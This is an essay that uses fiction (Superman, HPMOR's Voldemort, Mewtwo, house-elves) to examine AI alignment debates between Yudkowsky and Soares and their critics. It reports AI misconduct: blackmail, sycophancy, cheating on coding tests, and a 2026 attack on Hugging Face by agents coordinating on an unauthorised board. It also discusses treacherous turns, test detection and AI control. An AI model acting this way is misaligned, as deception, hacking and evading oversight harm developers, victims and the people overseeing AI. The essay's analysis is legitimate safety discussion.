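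Mewtwo's motives are also very human. The narrator of *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025), a story about AI destroying humanity, complains that people's imaginary gods and aliens always think like people from the same period. Mewtwo wants privacy and safety, as a human prisoner would, and would have good reason to resent being made ill. But a superintelligence could plan a treacherous turn without resenting anything. A reader who took Mewtwo as a guide might conclude that kinder treatment would make any captive mind safe.

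Ordinary pokemon are captives too. The balls that hold them contain programs that condition them to obey commands and not to attack people. Red, one of the heroes, finds that he can loosen this conditioning with his own psychic powers. The pokemon may then fight better, because its instincts are often more efficient than its trainer's orders, but it might attack a person. His friend Leaf is working on a version of the conditioning for pokemon that return to the wild. Like the Unbreakable Vow, it would forbid one thing, in this case attacking people, and leave them free to follow their other instincts.

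Leaf also meets an old woman who thinks people have lost their respect for pokemon. When Leaf suggests that catching one of the giant birds that bring storms would save many lives, the woman asks who its trainer would be and what that person would do with such power. Anyone proposing to build a perfectly corrigible superintelligence would have to answer the same questions.

### Servants and masters

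Some writers apply these figures to existing AI. Schlesinger's *Demon Oriented Methodology* likens training a language model to summoning a demon, with a circle of human operators who guide it through reward and punishment. The comparison captures how people can call up a model without fully understanding it. But the demons of folklore have wishes before anyone summons them, whereas training shapes whatever a model wants, if it wants anything.

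Voldemort narrates a satirical essay on LessWrong. He claims to have saved the world in HPMOR, and says that none of the people he killed mattered because they were fictional. After listening to people describe their plans for controlling AI, he thinks they have obviously never created "a magical slave race" before. He advises them to be much crueller and more deceitful.

The joke depends partly on his record, since threats and armed followers didn't save him from Harry. His advice also undermines his excuse for the murders, which is that his victims weren't moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake). He wants AIs to be able to suffer so that they will fear their makers, but that ability would make them moral patients. He would be creating victims in order to control them, and giving them the same reason for revenge that Giovanni has given Mewtwo.

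| Figure | What it makes vivid | What it leaves out | Whether the author meant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound demon | An exact order can be disastrous even when the servant obeys it | The heroes can start again after each mistake | Yes. The plot includes a real AI design |
| The Outcome Pump | A result can match the request and defeat its purpose | The device understands nothing and has no plans | Partly. Yudkowsky says the example isn't literally about an AI, but that its point applies to one |
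| Mewtwo | A captive can hide its intentions even from someone reading its mind | Its motives are close to a human prisoner's | He isn't known to have said so |
| Voldemort as adviser | A cruel master gives his servants reasons to turn on him | It assumes that AIs could be made to suffer and fear | Yes. The essay discusses AI by name |

The Pump feels nothing, so nobody can mistreat it. The demons might have feelings, but they hate everyone, and Yudkowsky had them push trains and hold up aeroplanes without discussing whether they minded. The question of mistreatment is much harder to ignore with Mewtwo, whose makers gave it an illness.

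A servant that wants to serve is a harder case. Rowling's house-elves are slaves, and most of them say they like it. Hermione campaigns to free them anyway, which offends many of them. An AI's makers would partly choose what it wanted, so its contentment would be weak evidence that they were treating it fairly. But if it really wanted nothing except to be useful, setting it free might not do it any good.

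Rowling's Voldemort never considers what his servants want, and he loses one of his horcruxes as a result. He borrows a house-elf named Kreacher to test the defences around the horcrux, then leaves him to die. It doesn't occur to Voldemort that elves can magically leave places that wizards can't. Kreacher goes home and tells his master, who steals the horcrux.

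## What changes when the powerful being is a trained AI system

Voldemort could have predicted Kreacher's escape by asking what he would do if a master left him to die and he knew a way out. People predict each other this way all the time, and readers do it with Superman and Harry. Superman can fly, but he is lonely, worries about doing wrong and loves his adoptive mother. Harry is frighteningly clever, but he would do almost anything for his parents and friends. Readers expect kindness to win them over and cruelty to provoke them, and both characters usually react that way.

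This makes both characters poor guides to AI in one respect. Bostrom, who described the treacherous turn, has also argued for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore understand its makers' wishes without sharing them, as the con man does with his victim's. Pleading with it as Lois might plead with Superman would mean relying on a conscience it might not have.

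### Learning from human writing

The point seemed stronger in 2014, when people had no particular reason to expect an advanced AI to resemble a person. Today's leading systems are language models, which start as billions of random numbers. Developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous amount of human writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct words more likely. To predict what a widow says next in a novel, the model has to learn something about grief.

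The developers then train the model further to behave like a particular kind of assistant. Some write down the character they want, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. So although a current model never had a childhood, its behaviour has human sources.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have strange goals and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They list cases in which current AIs already seem to have alien drives: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update.

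Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that all of this behaviour is human. Hitler was a real person, and people flatter and blackmail each other. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. responded with the stranger example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. S.K. also pointed out that Grok's standing instructions had only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to this by playing Hitler.

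S.K. replied more convincingly that human drives wouldn't be safe either, since plenty of Germans with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. A commenter under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay also thought a single superintelligent human would be a serious danger, probably because of selfish preferences. Luthor says much the same about Superman. If language models do turn out to be rather human, *The Metropolitan Man* becomes a better, though not comforting, guide to them than it was when Wales wrote it.

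The resemblance may also be shallow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendly manner is weak evidence of what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that people could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

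A colleague's cookies, like Superman's rescues, do little to reduce suspicion, because a poisoner would bring cookies too. People eat them because they already know that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligences, so the argument is about how suspicious to be of one before seeing how it behaves.

Barnett and his colleagues do have other evidence. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no current model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying. Both are probably right, but then the good record is weak evidence of how a model that could succeed would behave.

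### The Kents as a model for training

Superman can also support the opposite moral from Luthor's. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, opens *Scary Smart* (2022), his book about AI, by imagining an alien child with superpowers who arrives on Earth and hasn't yet become a hero or a villain. Which he becomes depends mostly on who finds him. Jonathan and Martha Kent teach him to protect people, but greedy and aggressive parents would probably have raised a supervillain with the same powers.

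Gawdat compares AI to the young Superman and says it has already landed. He sees little point in locking it up, because the cleverest hacker always finds a way past the barriers, and that hacker will soon be a machine. He thinks people should try to make confinement unnecessary by being good parents, whereas Luthor looks for a way to stop Superman.

He supports this with examples of chatbots that picked up bad behavior from the people they talked to. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter bot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Stalin's terror within two weeks of its launch.

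Gawdat draws practical advice from this for ordinary people. In a talk to entrepreneurs, reported in EO's *Mo Gawdat on AI Ethics* (2024), he asked the audience not to use AI in any way they wouldn't want a daughter exposed to. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract from the book, he recommends praising helpful AI in public and refusing to click on whatever social media suggests. He concedes that this makes no difference while only a few people do it.

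Barnett and colleagues don't mention Gawdat, but one of their arguments supports his view. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek sugar when it was scarce and produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like learning during a lifetime. Evolution can only alter an animal's genes, and a human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. Gradient descent can adjust every connection in a model directly. They add that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

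S.K. answered that the argument fails for sex outside marriage, which people have kept having in societies that condemned it. Upbringing apparently shapes what people say is right more than what they do when tempted.

The direct reply to Gawdat is that training an AI isn't the same as raising a child. In *Scary Smart*, a blog post named after Gawdat's book, Wogsland (2023) called the analogy naive and asked why such a powerful child wouldn't turn out like the boy in *Brightburn*. In that 2019 horror film, a loving couple adopts a boy from a crashed spaceship, and he discovers powers like Superman's and starts killing people. The family in *Brightburn* is as fictional as the Kents, but the question is a good one.

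Parents can teach real children to be gentle because most children naturally want their parents' approval and feel bad when they see somebody cry. The Kents can teach Clark the same way because he already cares what they think. In Wales's version, the ship from Krypton built him that way by copying humans. AI developers can't assume that a model starts with anything similar. Training on human writing may supply some of it, but a model can learn to describe guilt without having anything that works like guilt.

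Much of a modern model's training also looks nothing like childhood. Developers give it large numbers of tasks, score the results automatically and reinforce whatever scored well. If a model passes a programming test by cheating and the scoring program doesn't detect it, training reinforces cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes an earlier Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Its developers didn't want that, just as the call centre manager didn't want staff to hang up on people.

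Gawdat probably also overestimates how much ordinary users contribute. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, but chatting with a current model usually doesn't change it. The company that owns the model decides which conversations, if any, go into later training. Even when users' reactions do count, kindness isn't enough. S.K. says GPT-4o's training rewarded flattery even though OpenAI's own Model Spec forbids it. People generally approve of answers that flatter them, so thousands of friendly users can make a model worse without meaning any harm.

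James Gunn's 2025 film *Superman* is also about this question. Grebey (2025), in *'Superman' Radically Reinvents the Man of Steel’s Parents*, called its treatment of Superman's parents one of the biggest changes anyone had made to his origin. Superman believes that his parents on Krypton sent him to serve humanity, because only the first part of their recorded message survived the journey. Luthor recovers the rest, which tells Superman to rule. Superman decides to keep living as the Kents taught him.

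This seems to support Gawdat, since a good upbringing defeats bad instructions, but from Krypton's point of view it is also a case of misalignment. Superman's first parents wrote down what they wanted, sent him where they couldn't correct him and got someone with different goals. People on Earth were lucky that his goals were better for them. AI developers who write down a character for a model are at least as much like Superman's parents on Krypton as they are like the Kents.

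Wales's Superman also grew up with the Kents, who gave him a conscience but not good judgement. On WhyLead's podcast *AI Is Humanity's Savior and Possibly Our Worst Mistake*, Gawdat again asked whether people will raise Superman or a supervillain. According to the podcast, he expects a dystopian phase first and blames it on human ethics.

### Many copies at once

A trained model is a file of numbers, and a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies at the same time. Superman, by contrast, can't catch an aeroplane over Metropolis while he is stopping a flood in China, and if Luthor kills him, there is no other copy of him.

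In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An agent here is a copy of a model that can run programs and take other actions by itself. In August, METR, which tests the abilities and dangers of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the report. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and hundreds were soon using it to obtain data. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model.

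Neither story prepares a reader for this. Luthor's sum uses a chance of one in a thousand that one being will turn on humanity. Suppose instead that each of 1,200 copies has a one in a thousand chance of doing something seriously harmful. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one does it is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 70%

But copies of one model have the same weights, so they may not behave independently. If they all behaved identically, the chance that any were harmful would fall to one in a thousand, but then all 1,200 would be harmful. The average number of harmful copies is 1.2 either way, though if the copies were independent, people would probably have to deal with only one or two.

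The agents in July did something between the two, as more than half of those on the board joined in, but not all. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that called another's activity malicious and decided not to take part. One reader wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 over whether copies of an AI would act as one. One thought they could because they would all be the same mind. Another pointed out that two copies of Stockfish, a chess program, play to beat each other, and that identical twins are still two people. Copies in different places also see different things. To work together, each would have to predict what the other would do, which would depend on what the other predicted about it, and so on without end.

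That is a difficulty for copies that can't communicate, but copies that can send messages don't have to guess. The agents in July had only a message board, yet hundreds of them joined the same attack. Copies of a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily cooperate on everything, but people shouldn't count on being able to set them against each other.

Voldemort is a closer match for a copied AI than Harry or Superman in one way, because his horcruxes let him survive when his body is destroyed. But he acts through one body at a time, so Harry has to defeat only one Voldemort.

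Copying also increases the power a single mind can have. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a 2025 interview with the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, said that if there were only a few superintelligent systems, they would effectively control everything, including armies of robots and the information people see. In the AI-box games, one player tried to persuade one gatekeeper, but copies of an AI could talk to everyone at once, each looking for a different person's weakness. A sceptic on Astral Codex Ten replied that people would still talk to each other and might compare notes.

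Developers also benefit from copying. Gawdat points out that when one self-driving car makes a mistake, every other car can learn from it. Nobody could quickly change Superman's temper, but a company that finds a dangerous fault in a model can retrain it once and replace every copy it runs, though not a copy that someone has stolen.

### Beings that arrive finished

Superman has all his powers when he first appears, so nobody in Metropolis could practise on a weaker version of him. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Voldemort can bind Harry in a few minutes because magic perfectly enforces the Unbreakable Vow. AI developers have no way to bind a model that reliably, but they build models in stages and can test each one before making the next.

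Barnett and colleagues think AI will become safe in the same way that cars and aeroplanes became safer. Engineers put those machines into use, found out what went wrong and changed the design. They say OpenAI did the same between its first GPT model and GPT-5, which follows instructions far better, and that no single breakthrough in alignment produced the improvement.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone and to resist changes to its goals. In their view, people can test safeguards only before that point, and the safeguards must then work on the first try, because an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. They think gradual growth in the AI's abilities wouldn't help much, and they compare the situation to people enslaving young dragons that will one day be big enough to look at each other, nod and roast their owners.

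Barnett and his colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons that grow slowly would behave, because dragons don't exist. They also doubt that there is such a sharp line between AIs that people can switch off and AIs that can take over the world. Microsoft can't easily take over the world, but nobody can easily switch it off either, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position. They argue that if people gradually bred cleverer humans over many generations, there would be plenty of time to notice problems. S.K. thinks this comparison makes AI look too safe, because the cleverer humans would keep most human instincts.

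Developing a model in stages fixes only the faults that show up in testing. Suppose a model has 1,000 faults that testers can see and one that appears only when the model is strong enough to defeat its developers. If each round of testing removes nine-tenths of the visible faults, three rounds will remove 99.9% of them but make no progress on the hidden one, which might kill the developers. More faults will stay hidden if the model can tell when people are testing it.

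Barnett and his colleagues can reasonably ask for evidence that such a fault exists. But by their own account, a gradual approach depends on people noticing problems in time, and the July attack is mixed evidence on whether they do. It fits their prediction that AIs would cause limited trouble before they could cause unlimited trouble, and the investigators had about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. However, Greenblatt reports OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the problem was visible about two months before the attack.

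In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That it might be the last is a guess, as is the expectation that a long series of useful warnings will follow.

METR wants outside investigators to look into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its cause. Luthor could never investigate Superman this way. He can photograph Superman's nose and study his working hours, but he can't go through a record of every experience that formed his character.

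METR says a full investigation might take weeks or months. A company can stop training while it looks for the cause, but its rivals can carry on. Gawdat told the entrepreneurs that if one country slowed down, others would speed up. Luthor has no rival building a second Superman less carefully, so he can take as long as he likes with the first.

### Who gets to decide

Luthor and Voldemort each decide alone, though Luthor has the excuse that he must keep his plans secret. Nobody in 2026 has that excuse for deciding alone about AI, because governments, companies and millions of users already argue about it openly.

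Yudkowsky wrote a version of Voldemort, but he doesn't recommend making decisions the way Voldemort does. The last chapters of his book with Soares call for countries to agree to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a disappointed reader, mentions that Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to bring 100,000 people to Washington to demand a treaty. A similar march against Superman in Metropolis would only have shown him who his opponents were.

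Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought such a treaty was realistic, because countries have already agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others replied that the great powers built those weapons first and then agreed to limits that left them with plenty, whereas they would have to give up superintelligence before anyone had it. They added that compliance would be harder to check, since instruments on the other side of the world can detect a nuclear test but not a programmer's idea. Supporters answered that the programmer would still need a huge computing centre to use the idea, which is difficult to hide, and that some employees would probably report an illegal project.

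For now, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI gave METR access and didn't pay for the assessment, but their agreement excluded several questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. One reader in the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* discussion wanted the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a plane crash, and thought the law should require it if companies wouldn't agree.

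Public institutions wouldn't necessarily have stopped Luthor, since he uses both the government and the news industry in Gunn's film. The Ringer describes him going on cable news to call Superman a would-be despot, and offering himself to the American government as the solution to problems he is creating. It is harder to deal with a man who persuades everyone else to make a decision for him than to condemn one who makes it alone in secret.

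### Luthor as an artist

A month before the film came out, Gunn himself compared Superman to AI. The Fandomentals' *Lex and Superman Are Like AI & Artists* (2025) quotes him telling *Rolling Stone* that "Lex looks at Superman like artists look at AI." He explained that Luthor has done unparalleled things and is used to being the greatest man in the world, but then somebody turns up who has done nothing to deserve his abilities, and people talk about nobody else. Gunn thinks the fear of being replaced drives Luthor, and said he could relate to it.

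This differs from the fear in *The Metropolitan Man*. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator doesn't expect it to exterminate humanity, and the complaint doesn't require the AI to have bad goals. A perfectly good Superman would replace Luthor as thoroughly as a wicked one, and probably more so, since people love him for being good. Solving alignment would remove the danger Wales describes but not the one Gunn describes, so people who quote Gunn's remark to support warnings about extinction are using it to make a different point.

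The remark alarmed the Fandomentals' critic until she saw the film and took it as Luthor's flattering view of himself. She thought he was more like the businessmen who sell AI art, because he values only the product. Luthor makes a clone of Superman called Ultraman, which has Superman's strength but no character, and shouts moves for it to repeat. Ultraman does exactly what its master says, but its obedience doesn't benefit the people it fights.

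### Parables and evidence

Barnett and colleagues also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses parables in place of evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts is about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs would have alien goals includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but by their account almost no research. They thought the book's theory could explain anything after the event but predicted nothing beforehand, and called it closer to theology than science.

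They have an interest in the outcome, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of destroying the world. But other reviewers had similar complaints. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's case a "daisy chain of thought experiments". In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book full of examples that don't quite make sense. Transformer's *Book Review* took the warning seriously but called the book a chore to read.

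S.K. defended the book by calling its metaphors an unfortunate quirk of Yudkowsky's and restating the argument chapter by chapter without them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* came from a reader who wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case and mostly found it in the book. A commenter under the repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that some evidence can't exist yet, because the worrying behaviour may not appear until AIs are much more capable. When researchers do produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour was possible.

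The defence works for the claim that a superintelligence could have alien goals and that people might not find out in time. A logical argument can establish that this is possible, and a parable can help someone understand how it would happen. But "everyone dies", in the book's title, is a claim about probability, and no number of parables can show how likely it is. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that matters is whether the book is right. Answering it requires evidence about how trained systems behave as they become more capable.

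Barnett and his colleagues use parables themselves, such as the colleague with the cookies and the genetically engineered humans. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, which also begins with a parable, noted that every chapter of the book begins with one.

The complaint was aimed at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not at *The Metropolitan Man* or HPMOR, which are novels and aren't offered as proof of anything about AI. Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence, using the *Terminator* films as an example. A film about murderous robots doesn't make such robots more likely, but people who have seen it tend to start from its scenario when they think about AI. The same applies to more careful stories. Readers can't learn from *The Metropolitan Man* how often an offer like Superman's would be sincere, because Wales chose to make this one sincere.
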